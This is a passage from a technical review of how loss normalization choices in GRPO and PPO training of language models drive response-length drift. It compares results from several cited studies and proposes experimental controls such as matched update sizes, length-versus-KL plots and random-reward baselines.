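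In a large group, VL Norm at $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of the short correct answer four times as much as that of the long one, as the sequence mean does. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the ratio is $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$, and only $\alpha = 0$ gives equal increases. VL Norm keeps the sum of its weights constant, which removes one source of changing scale, but it is still biased in direction for any positive $\alpha$. Lower variance may justify that bias in other settings, but it makes VL Norm unsuitable as the unbiased arm in an experiment on length drift.

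### Matching the size of updates

The easiest control is to tune the learning rate separately for each divisor. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tuned it separately for three training objectives, trying rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$. One objective worked best at $10^{-6}$ and the other two at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, so a shared rate would have put at least one at a disadvantage. The researchers added the highest rate after the previous maximum looked best for one objective, which guarded against choosing a rate at the edge of the grid.

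An experiment on divisors should report length curves at every learning rate, not only the one with the best accuracy. If the length difference has the same sign at every rate, learning speed is unlikely to explain it. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* shows why one rate is not enough. On Qwen3-4B, the ranking of sequence-mean and token-level averaging reversed between its two learning rates, although that ranking was based on scores, not length.

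A sweep can also vary the other settings that interact with scale. The 18-run grid in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) varied the learning rate, KL weight, clipping limit and other settings, but not the divisor.

Matching the updates directly is stricter. The researcher measures the size of each update after Adam has acted and rescales it to a common target. Rescaling the loss beforehand would have little effect, because Adam cancels most of the rescaling. The researcher can instead match the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update, measured on a fixed set of prompts. For small steps, this divergence grows with the square of the step size, so if one run's updates produce four times the divergence of another's, halving the first run's step size makes them match. The researcher needs to redo the matching regularly,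 because the ratio between two divisors changes as responses get longer.

Schwab's simulation appears to be the only published comparison of length weighting that matched update size, and it did so only at the start. He multiplied the plain update by 1.03, the length-weighted one by 6.17 and the one divided by mean length by 93.0, so that all had the same initial norm. He then repeated the plain and length-weighted runs at half and double the step size:

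| Step size | Early change in return, plain | Early change, length-weighted | Final return, plain | Final return, length-weighted | Average over the run, length-weighted minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | +0.012 | −0.002 | 0.933 | 0.948 | −0.014 |
| 1× | +0.021 | −0.004 | 0.955 | 0.971 | +0.002 |
| 2× | +0.036 | −0.004 | 0.972 | 0.982 | +0.007 |

The early fall under length weighting appears at all three learning rates, so changing the step size within this range does not remove it. The ranking by average return reverses between the lowest and middle rates. His process has only nine parameters and uses plain gradient steps, which makes matching much easier than in a language model trained with Adam.

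A check that takes less compute is to calculate the step the other divisor would have produced. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) calculated during training how far part of a model would have moved if Adam had divided the same gradients by a different constant. A researcher could similarly multiply the gradients from a constant-divisor run by $L/\bar T$ and feed them to a second set of Adam averages. Before ratio clipping takes effect, these averages give the step that dividing by the batch's total token count would have produced from the same samples.

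Every run should at least record the gradient norm before clipping, the share of updates that norm clipping shrinks, and the share of tokens that lose their gradient to ratio clipping. The loss value can't replace these measurements. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that the imbalance between positive and negative advantages under token averaging appears in the loss curve. On the first update from the group of four, the loss is 0 under the sequence mean, 0.5 under token-level normalization and 0.1 under the constant. The loss is zero under the sequence mean because the advantages cancel, but the gradient can still be large.

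Finally, researchers can plot response length against the KL divergence from the base model as well as against training steps. Suppose two runs both add 100 tokens for every 0.01 increase in KL per token, but one takes 100 steps to do this and the other takes 200. At step 200 their mean lengths differ by 100 tokens, but their curves of length against KL coincide, so the difference comes only from how fast each run moves away from the base model. The KL should be an average per token, because the total over a response tends to grow with length, so length would partly determine both axes.

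Plotting length against reward shows whether the two runs need different lengths to reach the same success rate, but the plot becomes hard to read once reward levels off. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after reward growth had slowed, so that part of the curve would be almost vertical. Only a plot of length against KL could show whether Dr. GRPO's responses were shorter because its policy had moved less.

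## Differences between base models

Replacing one loss divisor with another can lengthen one model's responses and shorten another's, even if both divisors produce equally large updates. The effect depends on the responses the base model writes before training, particularly how often they are correct and how the lengths of correct and wrong responses compare. The prompt template and token limit influence both.

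### Accuracy, length gap and spread

For 0/1 rewards, the covariance between reward and any property $X$ of a response is

$$\text{Cov}(X, R) = J(1-J)\,(\bar X_+ - \bar X_-),$$

where $\bar X_+$ is the average over correct responses to a prompt and $\bar X_-$ the average over wrong ones. We can apply this to the free-control model's two rates of change in mean length. Setting the constant $L$ to the mean length $\mu$ makes it match token-level normalization in a large group, and the rates become

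$$\text{token-level: } J(1-J)\,\frac{\bar T_+ - \bar T_-}{\mu}, \qquad \text{sequence mean minus token-level: } J(1-J)\,(\bar h_- - \bar h_+),$$

with $h = T/\mu + \mu/T - 2$. The quantity $h$ measures how unusual a response's length is for its prompt. It is 0 at the mean length, 0.5 at half or twice the mean, and 2.25 at a quarter or four times the mean.

Under token-level normalization, the length gap $\bar T_+ - \bar T_-$ determines the direction of drift. Switching to the sequence mean adds length if the wrong responses are more unusual than the correct ones, and removes length if the correct ones are more unusual. A model whose wrong responses ramble fits the first case. The second can arise when a model keeps generating text after solving the problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues show an example in which a weak model reached the right answer, then continued aimlessly until the token limit.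 The response still received a reward of 1.

Accuracy affects the size of both rates but not their sign. The factor $J(1-J)$ is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.05 at either 5% or 95%. Standardizing advantages replaces this factor with its square root, 0.5 and 0.22, so the divisor affects models that almost always fail or almost always succeed more than it would without standardization. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* links the direction to accuracy, but the advantages of correct and wrong responses cancel at any success rate, so the link holds only if accuracy happens to correlate with a particular pattern of lengths.

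### Prompt templates

The same model can have very different success rates under different templates. Liu and colleagues measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

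With the R1 template, the 7B model would start training with almost every response wrong and almost every advantage zero, so the choice of divisor would hardly matter at first. The same template helped Llama and DeepSeek models, because it made them more likely to answer a question instead of continuing its text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined to their answers, which would explain why these models do best without a template.

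Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with Dr. GRPO under three of these prompts, leaving out the worked examples, and on four question sets. With a suitable question set, accuracy reached about 40% under every template. Under the R1 template, accuracy plateaued lower on narrow question sets. Under the Qwen-Math template, the best final result came from GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than those in the benchmarks. They conclude that an ill-fitting template destroys ability that training then has to rebuild. Early length drift in such a run could partly come from the model relearning how to answer. These experiments can't show whether the template changes the effect of a loss divisor, since every run used the same loss and the results are accuracy curves.

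Templates can also change the spread of response lengths. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. In preliminary runs, complex prompts made the weaker models write large amounts of irrelevant text early on, which destabilized training. The researchers therefore gave four models a plain question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the others a chat format that asks for a boxed answer.

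One of those four was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in the main comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO. That comparison used the R1 template, which also requires a particular format. If the template made some wrong answers ramble, it raised $\bar h_-$, and the length divisor would have lengthened responses more than under a plain prompt.

### Room below the token limit

A token limit caps how far a response's length can exceed the mean for its prompt. For a prompt with a mean length of 1,000 tokens, a response at a limit of 2,048 has $h = 0.54$, while one at a limit of 8,192 has $h = 6.3$. Very long responses can therefore make the two normalizations differ much less at the lower limit, and a model whose responses are already close to that limit can lengthen them only a little under any loss.

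Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only one of the ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* whose responses did not grow notably, even though its average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. PPO and GRPO produced similar final lengths. Among responses that ended normally, average length stayed about the same, and most of the fluctuation in overall length came from changes in the share of truncated responses. The model's context of only 4,000 tokens may have limited growth. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that it had little need for longer solutions because it already did well on the MATH problems in its training set.

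The limit on response length can reverse the effect of a change in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with and without a mask that removes overlong responses from the loss. The mask led to shorter responses at a limit of 8,000 tokens and longer ones at 20,000. At the higher limit, the truncated responses were often repetitive or never-ending. At the lower limit, more of them were long but sensible reasoning, so the mask removed useful examples of long solutions. The results of comparing divisors at a single limit may therefore not hold for a model that needs a higher one.

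### Sign-length coupling

The most direct test of whether the base model matters is *Balanced Aggregation*, from May 2026. It starts from the imbalance between positive and negative totals under token-level normalization. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. The standardized advantages are then $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for correct responses and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for wrong ones. With $N$ tokens in the group, the $k$ correct responses contain $k\,\bar T_+$ of them, so the positive total is

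$$\frac{k\,\bar T_+}{N}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar T_+.$$

The negative total is the same expression with $\bar T_-$. If wrong responses are twice as long as correct ones on average, their total is twice as large. The paper calls this sign-length coupling. Under the sequence mean, both totals equal $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$.

The proposed remedy, balanced aggregation, averages over the tokens of correct responses and over those of wrong responses separately, then adds the two averages with weights $k/G$ and $(G-k)/G$. The weight of a token becomes

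$$\frac{1}{G\,\bar T_+} \ \text{ in a correct response}, \qquad \frac{1}{G\,\bar T_-} \ \text{ in a wrong one}.$$

This method is the sequence mean, except that it divides each response's summed token loss by the average length of its class (correct or wrong) instead of its own length. In the earlier group of four, correct responses averaged 200 tokens and wrong ones 600, so each token has a weight of 0.00125 in a correct response and 0.00042 in a wrong one, and the positive and negative totals are both 0.5. A trainer that puts correct and wrong responses in separate micro-batches and divides each micro-batch by its own token count unintentionally produces the same weights. For rewards other than 0 and 1, the method weights the token counts by the size of the advantages.

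The imbalance has a limited effect. By Schwab's formula, weights that are constant within the correct responses and within the wrong ones preserve the direction of the true gradient. Token-level normalization and balanced aggregation both come close to this in a large group, so sign-length coupling changes only the size of the first update from a batch.

If token-level normalization and balanced aggregation produce different training results, the cause must therefore be the relative weights of prompts, the noise of small groups, or later updates on the same batch, when clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. The paper's loss curves don't distinguish between these causes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss stayed well above zero under token-level normalization and close to zero under the other two rules, as expected from the totals when wrong responses are longer.

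### Results on two Qwen models

*Balanced Aggregation* compares all three aggregation rules within the DAPO algorithm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run took 500 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. The learning rate was 0.000001 and the clipping limits were 0.2 and 0.28. For a given model and dataset, only the aggregation rule changed.

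The scores are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with eight sampled responses per problem. The table gives the highest score during training and the score at the last step, in percent:

| Model and training data | Sequence mean | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.78 → 34.46 | 35.95 → 33.64 | 36.34 → 34.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.47 → 44.81 | 48.76 → 43.60 | 49.28 → 46.95 |
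| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.05 → 31.72 | 35.39 → 32.92 | 34.23 → 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.12 → 46.14 | 48.42 → 43.49 | 48.79 → 46.40 |

On DAPO-17k, the ranking of the two standard rules depended on the model. Token-level normalization peaked 0.17 points higher than the sequence mean on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 0.71 points lower on Qwen3-1.7B. In all four settings, token-level normalization lost the most accuracy by the last step, between 2.3 and 5.2 points, while balanced aggregation lost between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

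The reversal appears in only half of the comparisons, although the paper presents it as a consistent pattern. On Polaris, token-level normalization had the higher peak on both models, and the ranking reversed only at the last step. On DAPO-17k, the sequence mean was ahead on both models at the last step. A different measure, the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of eight, peaked higher under token-level normalization than under the sequence mean in every setting.

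Many of these differences are also small. Two or three more correct answers among the 240 sampled for AIME 2024 would produce the 0.17-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper mentions no repeated runs, and a peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. The large drops under token-level normalization on Qwen3-1.7B are better evidence of a real difference, because they occur on both datasets.

To explain the reversal, the researchers tracked the coefficient of variation of response length (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and the length gap between wrong and correct responses during training. Lengths varied more in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its gap was generally smaller. The researchers argue that a wide spread makes the sequence mean worse because it then gives very little weight to the tokens of long responses, and that a wide gap makes token-level normalization worse through sign-length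 coupling.

With only two models, though, other explanations are just as possible. The models differ in size and training history. The token limit also appears to differ, at 2,048 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 4,000-token context is too short for the higher limit. A lower limit truncates more responses and compresses long lengths, which affects both statistics. Training Qwen3-1.7B at both limits would show how much of the reversal depends on the limit.

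The experiment is still well suited to studying length drift. Switching from token-level normalization to balanced aggregation changes the balance between positive and negative totals but keeps token weights equal within each class. Switching from balanced aggregation to the sequence mean keeps that balance and changes only the weights within each class. Curves of mean response length under all three rules would therefore separate these two effects, which the usual switch from token-level normalization to the sequence mean combines. The paper reports the spread and the gap over training but no such curves, so even the sign of the effect on mean length is unknown.

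### Pretrained and aligned models

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that the better normalization rule depends on the starting model. They compared token-level normalization with the sequence mean on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has only been pretrained, and Qwen3-8B, an aligned version that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions and reason. Responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens.

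On the pretrained model, token-level normalization gave faster learning and higher peak accuracy, especially on hard questions. On the aligned model, the sequence mean did better on most datasets. The researchers suggest that aligned models already reason reliably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful. This explanation mostly restates the result, and they didn't test it separately.

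In their baseline runs, the aligned models started with much higher accuracy and longer responses, and further training raised accuracy by only about 2 points. With gains this small, chance can easily change which of two losses ranks higher, and the published configuration lists only one random seed. Longer starting responses also leave less room for length to grow before it reaches the limit.

This pattern may explain the reversal in *Balanced Aggregation*. In Alibaba's naming, "Qwen3-1.7B" without "-Base" refers to the aligned version, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a pretrained model. If *Balanced Aggregation* uses these names the same way, both studies found token-level normalization more useful on pretrained models and the sequence mean more useful on aligned ones. But neither study reports length curves for its loss comparison, so the shared pattern applies only to accuracy. Liu, Liu and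 colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold outside the Qwen3 family.

### Llama-3.2-3B under GRPO

Llama models are a useful check because they start with much weaker mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with Dr. GRPO and the R1 template:

| Starting model | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Further pretrained on mathematical text (FineMath) | 6.0% | 14.8% |
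| Then pretrained on joined questions and answers (NuminaQA) | 0.14% | 20.7% |

The last model had the lowest accuracy before training and the highest after it. Initial accuracy under one template therefore poorly predicts how much a model can learn, although it still determines how many groups provide a gradient at the start.

Liu and colleagues also compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a Llama model. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, which they call a "double-increase". Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length, so they attribute at least part of it to GRPO's bias. Without that comparison, a reader could take the double-increase as a sign that the model had learned to reason at length. The text gives no lengths for these runs.

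The Llama comparison extends the result beyond Qwen, but it combines the same two changes as the Qwen2.5-1.5B comparison. Standardization gives the largest increase in relative weight to groups with only one or two correct answers, which are common when a model usually fails. It could therefore explain more of the length difference on Llama than on a stronger model.

### Length growth across model families

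*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten models using GRPO with token-level normalization, which was already the default in verl, and response length grew notably in nine of them. Length growth therefore does not require dividing each response's loss by its length, in Qwen models or in others. The runs kept advantage standardization and a small KL penalty, so some of the growth could still come from other parts of the loss.

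All ten runs used a 0/1 reward for correctness, about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and eight responses per prompt with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The growth took different forms:

| Base model | Training problems | Average accuracy | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3% → 29.2% | from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens in 80 iterations |
| Mistral-7B | easy | 5.3% → 18.6% | grew, with many truncated responses |
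| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6% → 49.6% | grew, with more checking and backtracking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3% → 55.2% | grew slowly |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2% → 59.5% | little change |

In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses that verified or revised earlier steps rose from almost zero to about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B produced such responses from the start, and their share barely changed. Mistral-7B's long responses contained incoherent text in several languages. Mean length would rise in both Mistral models, but the added text looked like reasoning only in Mistral-Small-24B.

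The table can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the training problems, because Zeng and colleagues matched problem difficulty to each model's ability. For two models, they also varied the difficulty while keeping the loss fixed. Mistral-7B's responses grew considerably longer on hard problems without becoming more accurate, while Qwen2.5-7B's responses became shorter on the easiest problems. The direction of length drift thus depended on how well the problems suited the model.

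Penalizing badly formatted answers also had opposite effects on length in two models. Llama-3.1-8B's responses lengthened rapidly without a gain in accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning became much shorter late in training. The effect of a format penalty on length can therefore depend on the base model, even when every run uses the same divisor.

The clearest evidence that the starting policy itself matters comes from Mistral-Small-24B. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 15,000 short worked solutions for either 100 or 500 steps, then trained both versions and the original with the same reinforcement learning recipe. The fine-tuned versions started out more accurate but reached a lower maximum accuracy and length than the original, and this limitation was stronger after 500 steps of fine-tuning. All three runs used the same architecture, context size and set of training problems.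 Repeating the runs with the sequence mean would show how the effect of the divisor changes with the starting policy, without the differences in model size and token limit that complicate the comparison of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Qwen3-1.7B.

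## Length measurements and reward controls

The average length of a model's wrong responses can rise during training even if its responses to each question stay the same length. A gap between two length curves is therefore evidence about the divisor only if both curves cover the same prompts and treat truncated responses the same way, and the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Even then, the gap doesn't show how the reward affected length. To test that, researchers also have to change the reward or choose which rewarded responses the model learns from.

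### Average length by outcome

Suppose a model always writes 300 tokens on an easy prompt and 900 on a hard one. Training raises its success rate from 50% to 90% on the easy prompt and from 10% to 20% on the hard one, without changing any lengths.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, correct responses | 400 | 409 |
| Mean length, wrong responses | 686 | 833 |
| Mean length, all responses | 600 | 600 |

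Wrong responses appear to grow by 147 tokens because most of the remaining ones answer the hard prompt. Correct responses also appear to grow because more of them now answer the hard prompt.

The earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixes prompts in this way. Liu and colleagues also give a figure for unformatted responses. All averages are in characters and leave out truncated responses:

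| Category | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |
| Unformatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 |

A change in the mix of the three categories can't explain the overall growth in length, because any mixture averages at most 1,039 characters before training and at least 4,965 afterwards. The mix could still explain why wrong responses are longer than correct ones.

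*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much of such a difference comes from the prompts. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and examined 16,384 of its responses. Of the shortest tenth, 92% were correct, compared with 14% of those that reached the token limit. The relation between length and correctness nearly disappeared within a single problem. In responses from several checkpoints of the same training run, a correct response was shorter than a wrong one to the same problem in about 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

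For a single prompt, the length difference between runs $a$ and $b$ splits exactly into two parts. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses, $J$ the success rate, and let a bar denote the average of the two runs:

$$L_a - L_b = \underbrace{\bar J\,(T^+_a - T^+_b) + (1-\bar J)\,(T^-_a - T^-_b)}_{\text{length within outcomes}} + \underbrace{(J_a - J_b)\,(\bar T^+ - \bar T^-)}_{\text{share of each outcome}}.$$

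The same formula can compare one model before and after training. If DeepSeek's success rate on formatted answers had risen from 50% to 90%, longer responses within each outcome would have added 5,191 characters to the average, and the larger share of correct responses would have removed 732. The formula treats all 500 questions as one prompt, so the 5,191 figure still includes the effect of changes in which questions fall under each outcome. Applying the formula to each prompt separately and averaging the results with fixed weights removes that problem.

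This takes many samples, because a prompt is usable only if each run produces both outcomes. With 8 responses per problem, Li and colleagues found both outcomes on 46 of 128 problems. With 32 responses, the count was 323 to 360 of 512, depending on the checkpoint.

Splitting the length gap by correctness describes the gap but doesn't identify its causes. If training with one divisor helps the model succeed on long attempts that used to fail, those responses move from the incorrect class to the correct one, and the average length of both classes changes even though the attempts haven't become longer. The total length difference on a fixed set of prompts still measures the divisor's effect, provided the runs started from the same model and differ only in the divisor.

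### Token limits, prompt sets and repeated runs

Mean length also depends on the token limit. One policy that Li and colleagues tested finished 73.5% of its responses under a limit of 5,120 tokens, 94.1% under 8,192 and 96.7% under 12,288. If $u$ is the truncated share, $M$ the limit and $T_f$ the mean length of finished responses, the measured mean is

$$(1-u)\,T_f + u\,M.$$

A rising mean can therefore come from longer finished responses or from more frequent truncation, and $T_f$ can fall while the mean rises. Researchers should report all three quantities, preferably from an evaluation with a higher length limit than the one used in training.

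The choice of prompts and token limit can reverse a difference in response length. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with runs in which a frozen critic supplied the reward. On training problems, with a limit of 5,120 tokens, length stayed flat under PPO and fell by 2% to 7% in the frozen-critic runs. In an evaluation with a limit of 12,288 tokens, the median response from one of the frozen-critic models was 13% to 19% longer than the PPO model's on AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 3% shorter on AMC problems.

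Curves logged during training are also less reliable when the trainer discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, as *DAPO* does. The retained prompts change as the model improves, and the change differs by divisor. Evaluating every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts, including those the trainer would discard, avoids this problem.

Three repeats of the same condition produced the range of 2% to 7%, so in that setting a difference of a few percentage points between two divisors could easily be chance. Reducing this uncertainty requires more training runs rather than more responses per model, because all responses from one model share the effects of its training run. With $n$ runs per divisor and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the difference between the divisors' means has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

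### Training on correct or wrong responses only

In an ordinary group, the divisor's effects on correct and wrong responses can cancel. Training on only one kind removes the cancellation. In the free-control model, with centred rewards, mean length $\mu$ and the sequence mean, the rates of change are

$$\text{wrong only: } J(1-J)\,\big(\mu\,\mathbb{E}[1/T \mid \text{wrong}] - 1\big), \qquad \text{correct only: } J(1-J)\,\big(1 - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[1/T \mid \text{correct}]\big).$$

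These follow from the general rate derived earlier, with the other class's advantages set to zero. For the example with four equally likely outcomes, a correct and a wrong response at both 100 and 400 tokens, they give:

| Responses used for training | Sequence mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong only | +0.14 | 0 |
| Correct only | −0.14 | 0 |

One-sign training under two divisors is thus a sensitive test of the mechanism Liu and colleagues proposed. Using only one divisor would be much less informative, because either the sign of the advantage or the divisor could cause the drift.

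*RL in Name Only?* is of the less informative kind. It compared GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with two simpler methods. The correct-only method raised the probability of correct responses, and the two-sided method also lowered the probability of wrong ones, with a fixed weight of 0.5 on each kind. The task was Countdown, with five responses per puzzle and a limit of 1,024 tokens. On test puzzles, correct responses grew slightly under GRPO and the two-sided method and stayed about the same length under the correct-only method. Wrong responses first became shorter under GRPO and the two-sided method, then much longer. Under the correct-only method, correct and wrong responses had similar lengths.

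The paper attributes the growth to wrong responses and to the length divisor. The results fit the first claim, but a change in the mix of puzzles answered incorrectly could explain part of the growth. Each puzzle has three or four numbers, and those with four are presumably harder and need longer work. GRPO solved 71.4% of the test puzzles and the two-sided method 65.9%, compared with 53.6% for correct-only training, so four-number puzzles may make up a larger share of the remaining errors under the first two methods. Plotting lengths separately for three-number and four-number puzzles would test this.

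The second claim has less support. The paper's final formula for the two-sided method weights every token in wrong responses equally, so it doesn't divide their loss by length. The experiments used verl, where token-level normalization was already the default for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and the listed settings include no other choice. If the runs kept that default, wrong responses grew longer without a per-response length divisor. The trainer also made several updates per batch, so clipping could have affected positive and negative advantages differently.

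Wrong-only training on Countdown ended at 0% accuracy for both Qwen2.5 models, although the same method reached 55.3% and 76.0% on GSM8K. Length curves from the Countdown runs would be hard to interpret, because changes in length could come from the collapse in accuracy rather than the loss divisor.

Mu and colleagues did combine one-sign training with a change to the loss. They computed advantages from complete groups, dropped either the correct or the wrong responses, and updated the model on the rest. They then repeated both runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the unbiased GRPO variant from Liu and colleagues. As in their main comparison, the only indicator of length is how many points a model loses when the evaluation limit drops to 8,192 tokens:

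| Responses used | Loss function | Points lost, AIME 2024 | Points lost, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | GRPO | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| Correct only | GRPO | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Wrong only | Unbiased variant | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Correct only | Unbiased variant | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Under the unbiased variant, the gap between wrong-only and correct-only training shrinks from 1.51 to 1.20 points on AIME and from 2.35 to 1.68 on AMC. Most of the gap remains, so the divisor is unlikely to be its main cause. It is unclear whether the divisor contributes at all. Each score is an average over 64 evaluation runs, and in a separate check on a related model, four such averages differed by up to 0.78 points on AIME and 0.47 on AMC. Variation between training runs would add to that.

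Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model scored 9.6 points lower on AIME under the lower limit of 8,192 tokens. Wrong-only training reduced this drop to 5.3 points, which suggests that fewer correct answers ran past the limit. Penalizing wrong responses is usually expected to lengthen output instead. For the 7B model, the drop shrank from 16.0 points to 3.9. Training also used a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted a truncated response without an answer as wrong. The formula for wrong-only training allows this result because its rate turns negative when wrong responses are long enough that $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[1/T \mid \text{wrong}]$ falls below 1.

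### Random rewards

A run with random rewards can serve as a baseline. The trainer assigns each response a reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin, switches off any format reward or overlong penalty, and keeps everything else the same. The advantages then carry no information, so the average update is zero under all three normalizations, as derived earlier.

With fair-coin rewards, the first update is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. This is because exchanging all zeros and ones in a batch reverses the sign of every advantage, and both versions of the batch are equally likely. Adam and gradient clipping preserve this symmetry, so neither can introduce a preferred direction on the first step. If 10% of the rewards were 1, the average gradient would still be zero, but Adam and clipping are nonlinear and could make the average update nonzero.

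Clipping probability ratios can break the balance when the trainer reuses a batch. Suppose the end token has probability 0.9 at some position. As explained earlier, clipping then limits only the updates that lower this probability. If the model instead samples a continuation with probability 0.1, positive updates lose their gradient once that probability rises above 0.12, and negative updates lose theirs once it falls below 0.08. The upper limit is slightly closer in log-odds, so clipping favours the already likely choice in both cases, which here is stopping. At a position where continuing has probability 0.9, clipping favours continuing. Even with a constant divisor, the direction of any drift in length therefore depends on whether the base model already tends to stop or continue.

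*RL in Name Only?* discusses two studies in which random rewards improved performance or exploration. It argues that such rewards mainly disturb advantage estimates, and that these estimates are inessential because its two-sided method performs well with fixed weights. But that method still needs a verifier to separate correct from wrong responses, and random rewards scramble this separation too. The results it describes also concern performance, so they don't show how random rewards affect length.

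Making only one update per batch removes ratio clipping. Li and colleagues used this setting in their main experiments, and the clipped share was exactly zero. It also made training more stable. Policy entropy collapsed or grew out of control in 23 of 29 runs with several updates per batch, compared with 8 of 45 runs with one. These runs also differed in starting model, reward and batch size, but none of the 25 single-update runs with 1,024 responses per batch failed. Comparing the two settings in a random-reward experiment could show how much length drift comes from reusing the batch.

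Without clipping, noise still moves the policy, and noise can raise average length. Take the earlier policy in which one weight $z$ sets the same end probability at every position, so that mean length is $1 + e^{-z}$. If random updates leave $z$ unchanged on average but spread it across repeated runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spread is roughly normal, the average over runs becomes

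$$1 + e^{-z_0}\,e^{\sigma^2/2},$$

where $z_0$ is the starting value. Starting from 250 tokens, a spread of 0.2 gives an average of 255 and a spread of 0.5 gives 283. The median run stays at 250 in both cases. Lengthening a response by a given factor adds more tokens than shortening it by the same factor removes, which pulls the average up.

Two divisors that produce different amounts of noise could therefore lead to different average lengths under random rewards, even if neither pushes length in any direction. Comparing median runs, or averaging the logarithm of length, reduces this problem. The spread of the random-reward runs also roughly indicates how much chance variation to expect under the correctness reward.

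### Rewards with a known length dependence

Training with a reward that deliberately favours some lengths tests whether an experiment can detect reward-driven length drift. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the reward favoured shorter responses because of an error in a learned critic. Li and colleagues trained a critic with PPO to predict whether a response would be correct, then froze it and used its last-token score instead of a verifier as the reward for further training. The score fell as responses grew longer, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, where its correlation with length was −0.43.

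To correct for this, Li and colleagues estimated how the score changed with length separately for correct and wrong responses, and subtracted the resulting curve. The curve ran from +0.108 for the shortest responses to −0.129 for the longest, so subtracting it lowered the reward of short responses and raised the reward of long ones. They applied different amounts of the curve in four runs, and measured the strength of the correction as its spread within a group, divided by the score gap between correct and wrong responses.

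| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in length | Truncated at the end | AIME 2026, peak → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8% → 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2% → 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4% → 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2% → 16.2% |

All four runs used PPO with token-level normalization, one update per batch and no penalty for departing from a reference model. Only the reward differed, so the reversal from −35.2% to +33.6% is reward-driven length drift. The reversal is large compared with the differences between repeats in the same study, which were a few percentage points.

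The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, so the four percentages aren't directly comparable as measures of the effect's strength. Dividing by the number of steps gives roughly −40%, −3%, +6% and +13% per 100 steps, in the same order. Truncation also limits the last value. Responses in that run averaged 3,812 tokens at the start, so the 5,120-token limit allowed their average length to grow by at most 34.3%, and the actual growth was close to that.

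The added text in that run had little to do with solving problems. The number of times a response stated its own answer rose from 1.8 to 68, while exact repetition stayed at about 1% and entropy barely changed. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated more strongly with restatement (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). Length experiments should therefore examine what text the model adds.

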